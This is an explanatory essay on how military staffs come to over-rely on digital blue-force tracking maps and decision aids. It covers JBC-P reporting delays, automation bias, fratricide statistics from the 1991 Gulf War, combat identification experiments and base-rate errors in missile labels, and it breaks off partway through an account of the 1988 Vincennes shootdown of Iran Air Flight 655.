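# Overreliance on digital operating pictures and decision aids in military command

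## How a headquarters gets its picture, and what overreliance means

A military headquarters cannot see most of the units it directs. For most of the twentieth century, its staff learned where those units were from radio and telephone reports and plotted them by hand on a paper map. Software now does much of the plotting. Vehicles report their own positions automatically, radars and drones add what they detect, and several headquarters view the result on a shared display called the common operating picture. Other programs, called decision-support systems, process data and recommend an identification, a target or a course of action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name two already in use: the American Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, and Ukraine's Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data.

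Overreliance means, roughly, following such a tool further than is justified. To define that limit more precisely, it helps to know first what information goes into an icon on the screen.

### One position report, from vehicle to screen

A single armoured vehicle in an American brigade can illustrate how a headquarters gets its picture. The brigade uses Joint Battle Command-Platform (JBC-P), the successor to the Blue Force Tracker sets that US forces carried in Afghanistan. JBC-P is a convenient example because its faults are documented. *Joint Battle Command* (2015), by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes what went wrong when the Army and Marine Corps tested a new version of the software in the desert of Texas and New Mexico in 2014. That version has since been replaced, so its error rates are no guide to today's software, but any such system has to go through the same steps in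 some form.

A vehicle's position report starts with a GPS receiver, which calculates where the vehicle is. If the receiver has lost its satellites, or an enemy is transmitting imitation GPS signals, the position is wrong from the start and every later step passes it on unchanged. A vehicle whose set has failed sends nothing. Enemy vehicles never report themselves, so on JBC-P somebody has to learn of them and add them to the map. An empty area on the map can therefore mean that the ground is empty or that nobody has looked there.

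The vehicle's set then encrypts the position and sends it to a satellite, and a network operations centre rebroadcasts it to the other sets. JBC-P cannot function without that centre. A tank's position may therefore pass through a satellite and a fixed site in Maryland before reaching another tank across the road.

This journey delays the picture. Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system’s next gen comes closer to real time* (2008) quoted the official responsible for the aviation version, who called the picture a "snapshot" and admitted that it fell short of the stated requirement. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012), a weaker source, put the delay on the older sets at up to five minutes, in which time a vehicle doing 30 kilometres an hour covers two and a half kilometres. Upgrades then cut the usual delay to seconds, but in late 2014, after the programme office had tried to fix a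 different fault, soldiers using JBC-P saw icons that lagged by half an hour to an hour. A patch for one company cut this to two or three minutes but slowed down images and graphics.

The official standard for "on time" is also looser than a commander might guess. For moving vehicles within five kilometres of each other, 75 percent of reports had to arrive within eight seconds. In the 2014 test DOT&E measured 87.2 percent, well above the requirement, but about one report in eight was still late or lost. The limit for command posts, which mostly stay put, was twenty minutes.

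The software keeps a running record of each object, called a track. When a report arrives, the software compares it with the existing tracks to determine whether the object is already on file. A friendly vehicle's message carries the sender's identity, so the match is easy. For something that a radar or drone has spotted, the software may have little to compare except position, speed and direction. If the match is wrong, the screen shows one object as two, or two as one. In JBC-P's logistics module, duplicates arose because operators could create the same radio tag twice, which made the same cargo appear at different places across the brigade.

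The track then needs a label. On Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system, sailors can assign an identity by hand or switch on rules that assign it automatically. These rules use the object's location, speed and course, and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) check, a radio challenge that a friendly transponder answers. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't answer and can be mislabelled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also describe a "drop-track" rule, which removes from the display anything that fits preset criteria for a false track, such as clutter caused by weather. The rule is sensible, but it will also remove a real object that fits those criteria.

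The last step is drawing the icon on a map, and this can also go wrong. JBC-P drew grid lines up to 1,500 metres out of place, so a correct position could appear in the wrong grid square. Icons for things that do not move can become outdated because no vehicle is there to correct them. According to StrategyPage, troops with Blue Force Tracker kept encountering roadside bombs that existed only on the screen, because nobody had updated the icons. A Marine Corps project officer said in an article on the news site MilitarySpot that JBC-P lets a commander see friendly forces "in real time" and that its data goes into the common operating picture. Any errors in that data can therefore pass to the next headquarters up.

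An icon's shape, colour and place on the map look the same whether the report is eight seconds or forty minutes old, and whether the position came from a satellite receiver or a sergeant's guess. Some displays fade old icons or keep the time and source of each report in a menu, but an officer scanning sixty icons does not open the menu for each one. Neither feature helps with an object that is missing from the map, because it has no icon.

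Some of the errors that soldiers caught in the 2014 test were obviously absurd. The system sent over 5,700 messages that showed command posts moving, at up to 200 kilometres an hour, although crews switch the set off and pack it away before a command post moves. Soldiers caught less obvious errors because somebody had a second source of information. Operators recognised most of the "ghost icons", friendly symbols in places where the unit was not, because they could see the vehicle in question nearby. Other errors were discovered in radio conversations. A staff twenty kilometres to the rear cannot see the vehicle, and a stationary icon that is 600 metres out of place will not look odd to them.

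### Showing, recommending, acting

A blue force display puts positions on a map and leaves the viewer to interpret them and decide what to do. A decision-support system makes recommendations, and some weapons also act. Aegis can do all three, depending on which rules the crew have switched on. In one setting, it displays a track and a sailor identifies it. In another, it picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who engage them by hand. In a third, it fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless somebody stops it.

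The boundaries between displays, recommendations and automatic systems are less clear in practice than on paper. A red icon marked "hostile" is formally part of a display, but for a gunner with ten seconds to decide, it works as a recommendation to shoot. A system whose recommendations the crew always approve works much like an automatic one. A useful question about any tool is what decisions it left to the person at the screen.

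### What the staff know, and how it goes wrong

The staff are trying to achieve what psychologists call situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), the standard account, divides it into three levels. Suppose a cavalry troop's icon has stopped short of a river. The first level is perceiving that it has stopped. The second is understanding that the troop cannot cross because the bridge is down. The third is anticipating that the battalion behind it will bunch up on the road within the hour and become a good target for artillery.

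Displays help most at the first level, but an error there carries into the levels above. If the icon is forty minutes old, the troop may already be across, which would make the whole inference worthless. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects staffs with AI-enabled systems to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. That is a clear gain unless officers came to understand the battle partly by plotting it.

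Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Suppose the troop's commander has just radioed that he is south of the river, but the screen still shows him north of it. A fire-support officer who clears artillery onto the south bank because the screen shows it empty makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. Now suppose there was no radio call, and the software fails to flash its usual warning that friendly troops are near the impact area. If the officer sees no warning and so doesn't check the troop's last written report, which is on the desk, he makes an error of omission, which means failing to act because no alert came.

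Complacency is closely related to automation bias, though researchers long studied the two separately. In complacency, attention slackens before anything has gone wrong, as when a watch officer stops comparing the screen with the radio log because the screen has been right for three weeks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as it does in a busy command post. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people responded when automation first failed after a run of correct performance. They treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the sign of complacency.

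People also err in the other direction, through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's output when following it would have been the better choice. The troops who kept finding no bomb where the screen marked one had good reason to stop trusting it. But a watch officer in their headquarters would be showing aversion by then waving a convoy past a fresh, well-sourced bomb icon because "those are always wrong".

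Information overload occurs when reports arrive faster than the staff can assess them. For example, a message that a bridge is down might arrive in one of four chat rooms at 02:10 and go unread until 02:50. In Endsley's account, attention and working memory are the critical limits on awareness, and a faster network does not increase either.

Skill decay is slower. A staff that has not kept a paper map for two years may find, when the screens fail, that nobody remembers how to turn radio reports into a plot. In their 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues raise the same worry about airline pilots after the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, because automation gives pilots fewer chances to practise the hard parts of flying. Whether staffs lose their skills in the same way has to be tested.

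### When reliance is too much

Much of the research uses a version of the simplest definition of overreliance, which is accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case when a person's first decision was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person switched. This is easy to score in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answer, but it is a flawed standard for judging a staff officer, as some simple arithmetic shows.

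Suppose an aid correctly identifies vehicles as either friendly or hostile 95 times in 100, an officer working alone does so 80 times, and their mistakes are independent. The two will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 19 of those and the officer in four. If the officer cannot tell which four, the best policy is to follow the aid every time. By the switching measure, those four cases still count as overreliance. An officer who avoided them by ignoring the aid would misidentify 20 vehicles instead of five.

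So the test has to look at what people had to go on at the time. Reliance is excessive when people follow the aid where the evidence available to them made it less likely to be right than their own judgement. With *E* for that evidence, they follow the aid even though

$$P(\text{aid right} \mid E) < P(\text{own judgement right} \mid E).$$

"Available" has to include information the staff could have gotten in time with a glance or a radio call, because otherwise a complacent staff that never checked would not count as overreliant.

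The fire-support officer who heard the radio call fails this test. A brigade commander passes it if they act on a ghost icon that nothing contradicted and nobody had time to check, even if soldiers die as a result. The outcome alone, good or bad, doesn't show whether someone relied too heavily on the system.

Frequent use of a system does not prove overreliance, because even near-total reliance can be appropriate. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job better and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

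*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes a different view. It holds that people who follow an accurate system on everything may do well but are merely complying, and that appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad. This objection has some merit in war, because the enemy tries to make past accuracy figures obsolete, and a staff that has stopped telling good advice from bad will be late to notice. But once the staff can find signs of a change, *E* has changed too, and blind compliance starts to fail the test. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) is closer to the test. It separates how often people follow the aid from how well they tell the situations apart, and compares them with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

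But the test is harder to apply. An experimenter can fix the aid's accuracy and control what each participant sees. An investigator after an accident already knows the outcome, has to reconstruct minute by minute what was on the screens and the radio nets, and can seldom work out actual probabilities. Often the investigator can say only whether there was strong contrary evidence.

### Bias, procedure and bad data

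Suppose a battery fires on its own side because an icon was wrong. The crew may have kept trusting the icon despite good evidence that it was wrong, which is individual bias. Their orders may have told them to trust the system. Or the data may have been bad, with no sign of the error. The cause matters because retraining the crew won't fix a software fault.

Bad data and overreliance can each occur without the other. The soldiers in the JBC-P test had plenty of bad data but did not rely on it too heavily. DOT&E found that they confirmed locations over chat and radio, which took extra time.

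Following procedure is easier to mistake for bias, because from outside both look like a person obeying a machine. Kahn and colleagues (2026) attribute the concern about passive operators mainly to human error, but make an exception for standing procedures that require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. The US Army's Patriot missile units came close to that. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics faulted the training for its rote drills. A crew trained this way is doing what the Army taught it when it approves what the system proposes.

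The test then applies to whoever wrote the order, given what they knew at the time. The 2002 guidance cited the short time a crew has once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile, and automatic fire may well be the better choice for such targets. A crew can have more time to check an aircraft, so using the same default for aircraft needs a separate justification.

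## Keeping track of friendly ground forces

American interest in tracking friendly vehicles owes much to the Gulf War of 1991. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 percent, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. The figure came as a shock because military writers had commonly put the usual share at two percent. The services started or sped up several programmes against fratricide, the military term for killing or wounding one's own or allied troops with fire meant for the enemy.

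### How crews came to shoot at their own side

Of the 35 dead, 28 were in vehicles. A tank gunner in the desert could hit a vehicle well before he could tell whose it was. Through a thermal sight, which shows heat instead of light, a distant tank may look like a small blob, much like a warm rock. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999) quoted a cavalry officer, Major Bill McKean, who called this gap between killing range and identifying range the main problem. Hillman (1993), in *Task Force 1-41 Infantry*, came to the same view from his own unit's experience in the war. Crews also had less chance than in earlier wars to notice and stop a mistaken attack, because a modern tank round often kills with the first hit.

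Tank crews also had trouble knowing where they were. A magnetic compass doesn't work inside a 60-ton steel vehicle, and in 1993 the Army was only beginning to fit its tanks with radio navigation.

In one incident, two American units were driving in parallel at night, and a low rise between them often hid them from each other. They passed on either side of some Iraqi infantry, who fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit's infantry carriers. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks and fired back, hitting several of the American carriers.

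A second incident ended better. A group of American tanks had halted to let another unit catch up, and a radio check indicated that all of that unit's vehicles were behind them. Two Iraqi tanks then crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Everything the crews had heard suggested that these were Iraqi too. But one gunner noticed that the wheels glowed hot in his thermal sight, as they do on American infantry carriers, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were the other unit's scouts, who had reported heading north but were driving west.

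Nobody in that group had a digital map, but the crews faced the same problem as a crew with an inaccurate one. A source they had good reason to trust had given them the wrong positions for friendly forces. The gunner also used a second source, his own sight.

Misidentification is usually only the last in a chain of errors. In an Army review of 58 cases of direct-fire fratricide from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, poor coordination caused 45 percent and misidentifying the target caused 26 percent. Better evidence comes from the National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles with lasers on their guns and detectors on their vehicles, and a computer records who shot whom. A RAND study of 83 battalion-sized battles there found 18 cases of fratricide. In half of them, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring unit was. In another third,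 he needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. He would have needed a device to identify the target itself only in the remaining sixth, where friend and enemy were close together.

In theory, a perfect map of friendly positions could have prevented 15 of the 18 cases. That is a strong argument for tracking, though the sample is small and the figure assumes that the map is complete and current and that the gunner looks at it. Identification devices might also have prevented more than the other three. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the same study for Congress, cites a computer simulation in which either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect identification eliminated fratricide. Supporters of each approach can therefore truthfully claim most of the same cases.

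### From orange panels to blue icons

During the war, the coalition used stopgaps. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes fluorescent orange panels, which dust and smoke often hid, and infrared beacons, which could reveal the vehicles' positions to the enemy.

Afterwards the Army developed the Battlefield Combat Identification System for vehicles. When a gunner used his laser rangefinder, the system automatically sent a coded radio query towards the target. If a friendly vehicle with a working transponder answered, a light came on in the gunner's sight. If no answer came, a recorded voice told him that the target was unknown. The whole process took less than a second.

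Blue force tracking gave the crew a map instead of querying the target. According to Bryant and Smith, the Army began fielding the system in 2002. Units used it in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In AFCEA's *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force*, Plavcan, an official speaking for the programme, said the system was not a true identification device because its data did not arrive in real time and a crew deciding whether to shoot would need a faster answer.

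Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004) cited a preliminary analysis that found friendly-fire casualties had fallen in the main fighting of March and April 2003. Plavcan added that, based on the information gathered so far, no unit with the tracking equipment had been involved in a friendly-fire incident.

That last fact alone is not enough to show that the equipment prevented incidents. Suppose one unit in ten had the equipment, and ten incidents struck units at random. Even if the equipment did nothing, the chance that none of the incidents would involve an equipped unit is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To judge the claim, one would have to know how many units had trackers, how much fighting they did and how many incidents occurred among the rest.

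In an early case in Afghanistan, an air strike by an American F-16 killed four Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farms, near Kandahar, in April 2002 (Airforce Technology). StrategyPage (2013), again a weak source, counts 55 incidents and 30 deaths in the US Army from 2001 to 2010. These figures are weak evidence of improvement since 1991, when 35 died in a war whose ground phase lasted about 100 hours. The later count covers only the Army, while the earlier one includes Marines. The fighting also differed, since long occupations with few tank battles give tank crews fewer chances to shoot each other.

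### Why the rates are hard to compare

Wilson, Head and Helton (2013), in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, describe fratricide rates as having risen steadily since the Second World War. The usual measure makes such a rise easy to produce. If *F* is the number of deaths by friendly fire and *H* is the number of all other battle deaths, the share is

$$\frac{F}{F+H}.$$

In 1991, friendly fire caused 35 deaths and enemy fire caused 113, so friendly fire accounted for 24 percent of the total. Had the Iraqis fought better and killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have made up 3.4 percent. An army could also halve its friendly-fire deaths and see their share rise. With 17 deaths from friendly fire and 20 from enemy fire, the share would be 46 percent.

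The share also depends on what the counter includes. The Gulf War figures give at least four answers for American casualties alone:

| What is counted | By friendly fire | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 35 | 148 | 24% |
| Wounded | 72 | 467 | 15% |
| Deaths and wounded | 107 | 615 | 17% |
| Deaths, leaving out clear munition failures | 27 | 148 | 18% |

The last row leaves out seven Marines whose vehicle was hit by a Maverick missile that malfunctioned in flight, and a soldier who died when an artillery round burst too early. Under the Army's narrower definition, these are accidents because nobody aimed at the men believing they were the enemy.

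Stars and Stripes (2003) noted that the figure of 35 leaves out the nine British Fusiliers killed by American A-10 aircraft in 1991. Including them raises the number killed by American fire to 44, about a quarter more. Friendly fire was a far worse problem for the British, accounting for nearly 80 percent of their casualties, a figure that Bryant and Smith take from an earlier British paper.

Finally, investigators in 1991 could identify friendly fire more reliably than their predecessors. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave traces of uranium on whatever they hit, so a quick test showed when an American tank had destroyed an American vehicle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* called the tally far more accurate than in past wars. Close study of an earlier war also contradicted the two percent figure. Doctors surveyed the casualties of a 1944 campaign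 on Bougainville, in the South Pacific, and attributed about 15 percent of the deaths to friendly fire. They autopsied roughly one in four of the dead, and in that group the share was 24 percent, the same figure that caused such alarm in 1991.

A steady rise in friendly fire since the Second World War is therefore doubtful, and so is any fall credited to tracking. None of these counts isolates the effect of the tracker. Between 1991 and 2003 the Army also changed its training, for example by sending stray friendly vehicles into exercises so that crews could practise not shooting at them. Isolating the tracker's effect would require comparing similar units, with and without it, in similar fighting. That is unlikely to happen in a war, but researchers can set up something like it in a laboratory.

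### What the icons leave out

A tracker shows only friendly units that carry a working device, at the places where they last reported. It omits units without one and shows the old position of any unit that has moved since its last report.

The easiest omission to calculate is movement. At 40 kilometres an hour, a report that is five minutes old can be

$$40 \times \frac{5}{60} \approx 3.3 \text{ km}$$

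out of place. If the vehicle may have turned since, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. Two columns that drive towards each other at that speed close 6.7 kilometres in five minutes, so a headquarters could be looking at a comfortable gap between units that have already met. The Army designed its question-and-answer device to work at up to 5.5 kilometres between ground vehicles, so a position error of this size is comparable to the distances at which crews have to identify targets.

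A brigade staff checking whether a battalion has reached the right valley can tolerate a position error of a few hundred metres, and often more. A position with that much error is useless to a gunner deciding whether to fire on a particular vehicle. Problems arise when someone makes the decision to fire using a map that is only accurate enough to track battalions.

Allied units often don't appear on the digital map at all. A coalition may come together in weeks, and its members may have incompatible tracking equipment or none. An American crew's map can show every American vehicle but not the British company next to it. The Office of Technology Assessment raised a related problem with identification equipment, which will not protect allies if the technology is too secret to share with them.

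For many years, soldiers on foot were also missing from the digital map. Seven of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire in 1991 were outside vehicles, and when Bryant and Smith wrote, the Army had put its tracking system only on vehicles. That was starting to change when StrategyPage's *Grandson of Blue Force Tracker Goes To War* (2013) reported that the Army was sending a version to Afghanistan that also equipped individual troops. A vehicle's icon still cannot show where its passengers go after they get out, unless they carry their own sets.

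These gaps all make it easy to assume wrongly that an empty area of the map contains no friendly troops. A blue icon is fairly good evidence that friendly troops are, or recently were, in the area, but a missing icon is much weaker evidence that they are not, and it gets weaker as the share of untracked allies and foot soldiers rises. A missing icon also doesn't help distinguish enemies from civilians, who never appear on a blue force display.

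### Shooting with a map in hand

Bryant and Smith tested how such a map affects the decision to shoot. Their 24 volunteers, mostly laboratory staff and students, each played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Friends and enemies walked into view one at a time, and the player could tell them apart by weapon, uniform, gait and whether the rifle was raised. Players in pilot tests had held back too much for fear of hitting friends, so the instructions said that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage.

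Each volunteer played one round with no aid, one with a rifle light that turned blue when they queried a friendly soldier, and one with a handheld map they could call up to see friendly soldiers as blue dots. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friendly soldiers than without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the light and the map, but volunteers were more inclined to shoot when they had the map.

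The map in that experiment updated instantly. In a second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, the dots lagged ten seconds behind in two of the four rounds. That is far shorter than the lags of several minutes that the researchers describe as typical of real systems, and someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers only about 14 metres in that time. Yet the volunteers shot significantly more friends in those rounds. They still hit over 90 percent of the enemies, but they were more willing to fire at anyone. When the map went back to real time in the last round, the mistakes fell to their earlier level, so tiredness doesn't explain the increase.

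In one of the delayed rounds, the researchers told the volunteers about the lag, but the warning made no measurable difference. The volunteers kept shooting friends at the higher rate, even though they knew the dots were old and could see the uniforms in front of them. This suggests that labelling each report with its age may not solve the problem.

The warned volunteers seem to meet the previous section's test for overreliance, which is whether people followed the aid when the available evidence made it less reliable than their own judgement. But they may have made more mistakes simply because a stale map is less help, even if they ignored it. The second experiment cannot rule this out because it had no round without a map. The first experiment provides some evidence of overreliance, since people without any aid leaned against shooting, whereas people with the stale map leaned strongly towards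 it. However, these were different groups of volunteers, and the tilt towards shooting with a real-time map in the first experiment did not recur in the second.

Another weakness is that everyone played the unwarned round before the warned one, so habits formed in the first may have carried over. The setting was also simple, with a shooter who never moved and one target at a time. Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse because of fear, noise and exhaustion.

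In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2018), 36 participants each led a section through a simulation to find and support another force that was under attack. They had a map with accurate tracking, inaccurate tracking or no tracking. They engaged the enemy faster with tracking than without it. Faster engagement helps troops under fire, but it also gives a commander less time to notice that an icon is in the wrong place.

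*An experiment on the utility of blue force tracker* describes a smaller trial with real soldiers that examined mental load. Two section commanders and eight soldiers carried out simple missions, using a tracker in half of them. The researchers found that the tracker was effective at that level and added no mental load. With only two commanders and deliberately simple missions, the results are weak evidence of how a tracker would affect a company commander who has four radio nets to follow.

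### When the aid gives an answer, and when it doesn't

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The rate of misuse, meaning too much reliance on the aid, was 0.27, and the rate of disuse, meaning too little, was 0.13. Misuse was more common at all three levels of accuracy.

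The results for the 60 percent aid are more informative than those for the 90 percent aid. If the slides were evenly split, guessing would have been right half the time, so participants who could see the slides well had little reason to trust the 60 percent aid. Some of what the researchers scored as misuse of the 90 percent aid may have been sensible, as it was for the officer with the 95 percent aid in the previous section. The participants were also students looking at slides, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

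In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had twelve soldiers shoot at targets with M16 rifles in an Army simulator, varying how well they could see and how reliable their identification aid was. Both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, but the aid's reliability had the stronger effect. They shot more friendly targets when the aid was unreliable, and how many more depended on how well they could see. Neither factor significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not meaningfully slow them down.

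Question-and-answer devices are hardest to interpret when the target doesn't reply. If a transponder answers, the gunner can be fairly confident the target is a friend, unless the enemy has learned to imitate the signal. A target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing. Bryant and Smith's first experiment left out this difficulty. Every friend in their game turned the light blue, so a player who shot whenever the light stayed dark would have been right every time. A soldier who learned that habit from the game would be a danger to coalition partners without working transponders.

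How dangerous depends on who is around. Leaving civilians aside, let *f* be the share of friends among the vehicles a crew meets and *r* the chance that a friend's transponder answers. If enemies never answer, then

$$P(\text{friend} \mid \text{no reply}) = \frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r) + (1-f)}.$$

A gunner hears the same recorded "unknown" whenever a target fails to answer, but the chance that the target is friendly depends on how many vehicles in the area are friendly and how many of those have transponders. If transponders answer 90 percent of the time and half the vehicles are friendly, a silent target has about a 9 percent chance of being a friend. In a rear area where 95 percent are friendly, the chance is 66 percent, and the crew would usually be wrong to shoot. If half the vehicles are friendly but half of those belong to an ally without transponders, only 45 percent of friends answer, and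 the chance is about 35 percent.

Crews can't do this calculation in a turret, but they can know roughly what kind of area they are in, and rules of engagement can specify whether to presume that an ambiguous target is friendly or hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment expected most shooters to hesitate before treating a lack of reply as grounds to fire. It also found that many of those who fired on friendly forces in 1991 were in no immediate danger and could have taken longer. Stricter rules would have added little risk for those crews. Against an enemy that shoots back just as well, the same rules could lead to more casualties from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

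## Identifying aircraft and missiles before firing

Air-defence crews often can't delay a decision to fire, whereas many of the tank crews who fired on their own side in 1991 could have waited a little longer. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers more than six nautical miles a minute, and a missile may be much faster, so the crew has to identify an approaching object while it is still too far away to see. They have to rely on their instruments and on what their colleagues say the instruments show.

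### From detection to firing

In the first step, detection, a radar picks up an echo and the computer works out the object's direction, distance and usually its height. The echo alone reveals little about what the object is. Radar operators on the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

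The computer then opens a track, gives it a number and sends it to other ships over a data link. An operator who selects the track sees its details as figures on his own console.

The next step is the IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a radio signal that triggers a reply from an aircraft's transponder. In 1988, military aircraft replied in Mode II, both airliners and military aircraft used Mode III, and Mode IV was a secure code for friendly forces. The investigators regarded only Mode IV as conclusive. Today, American aircraft also report their own position and identity over a data link called Link 16. According to Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, these reports reach the ships' screens automatically, without the pilot having to speak.

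People then do most of the comparing. They check the track against airline schedules, published air routes and the lanes set aside for returning friendly aircraft. They watch whether it is climbing or diving, listen for radar emissions, and may call the pilot on a distress frequency. If the pilot doesn't answer or turn away, they can't know whether the pilot heard them.

The next step is to classify the track. On Aegis, a sailor or a set of preset rules assigns its identity. Patriot's computers go further by distinguishing between types of missile, predicting where each will land and displaying the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Finally, a commander decides whether to fire, unless the crew has set the system to fire automatically.

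All of this has to fit into the time the object takes to come too close. If the radar detects it at distance *D*, the crew must fire before it reaches distance *d*, and it approaches at speed *v*, they have

$$t = \frac{D-d}{v}.$$

An aircraft detected at 47 nautical miles and flying at 380 knots reaches the 10-mile limit in just under six minutes. A missile that appears at 20 miles and flies at 600 knots reaches it in one minute. The commander gets only part of this time, because the early steps use up the rest. On Vincennes, about seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but the captain knew of a possible threat for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds.

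### Why most "missile" labels can be wrong

Suppose one track in 1,000 is a hostile missile. A classifier catches 99 percent of the missiles and wrongly labels 1 percent of everything else as a missile. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also gives the label to 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. The chance that a "missile" label is right is therefore

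$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{99}{99+999} \approx 9\%.$$

How often a "missile" label is right depends on how common missiles are. In a raid where one track in ten is a missile, the same classifier's "missile" labels would be right 92 percent of the time. An operator who knows only that the software is "99 percent accurate" could easily expect nearly every such label to be right, even when missiles are rare. A crew that learned to trust the labels in exercises full of missiles would trust them far too much on a day with hundreds of friendly aircraft and hardly any missiles.

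A second check can make a "missile" label much more reliable. Suppose all the harmless tracks are friendly aircraft whose transponders reply 90 percent of the time, whether or not the classifier has mislabelled them, and missiles never reply. About 100 of the 999 mislabelled aircraft would not reply, and neither would the 99 real missiles. A "missile" label on a track that does not reply would then be right about half the time.

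But if the ship's own IFF set has failed, no track will show a reply, and the chance that a labelled track is a missile is still 9 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the failure will think the chance is 50 percent.

Firing may still be right when there is only a 9 percent chance that the contact is a missile. On a simple count of expected losses, it makes sense if letting a missile through would be more than about ten times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft. A captain with several hundred sailors aboard might judge the missile that much worse when the aircraft is a two-seat fighter, but not when it could be a full airliner. If there is time, another check is usually better than firing or holding fire on the label alone.

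### Vincennes, 1988: correct data and false reports

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed for Dubai with about 290 people aboard. Its route led towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing everyone aboard.

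Kahn and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. They say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed its findings, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still a matter for human judgement.

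The crew labeled the track incorrectly. An operator first marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing instructions required ships to treat every track from Iran that way. About three minutes later, another operator tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large display that the captain and his senior officers used, and anyone who looked at the display after that saw the wrong label as part of the picture.

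Aegis had accurate raw data. Its recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off and sent a single Mode III code throughout. This was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove the aircraft was one, since a military pilot can also send Mode III.

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. The identification supervisor used a device that received replies from only one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He placed it over the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then didn't move it for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. The device picked up a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator,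 another member of the air-defence team, queried the track again and got only Mode III, but he remained convinced that it was a fighter.

Some 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the coordinator began to report that the aircraft was descending. It was above 11,000 feet and still climbing. Fogarty never fully explained this error. The coordinator may have called out distances, which shrink as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners took them for altitudes. Or he may have misread his console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit the event they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and American forces had received warnings about the Fourth of July weekend.

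Reused track numbers could also have caused confusion. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given it. Minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a Vincennes operator briefly called up that number. Fogarty found no sign that the data link had mixed up the two aircraft. That makes a software explanation less likely, but an operator could still have typed the wrong number.

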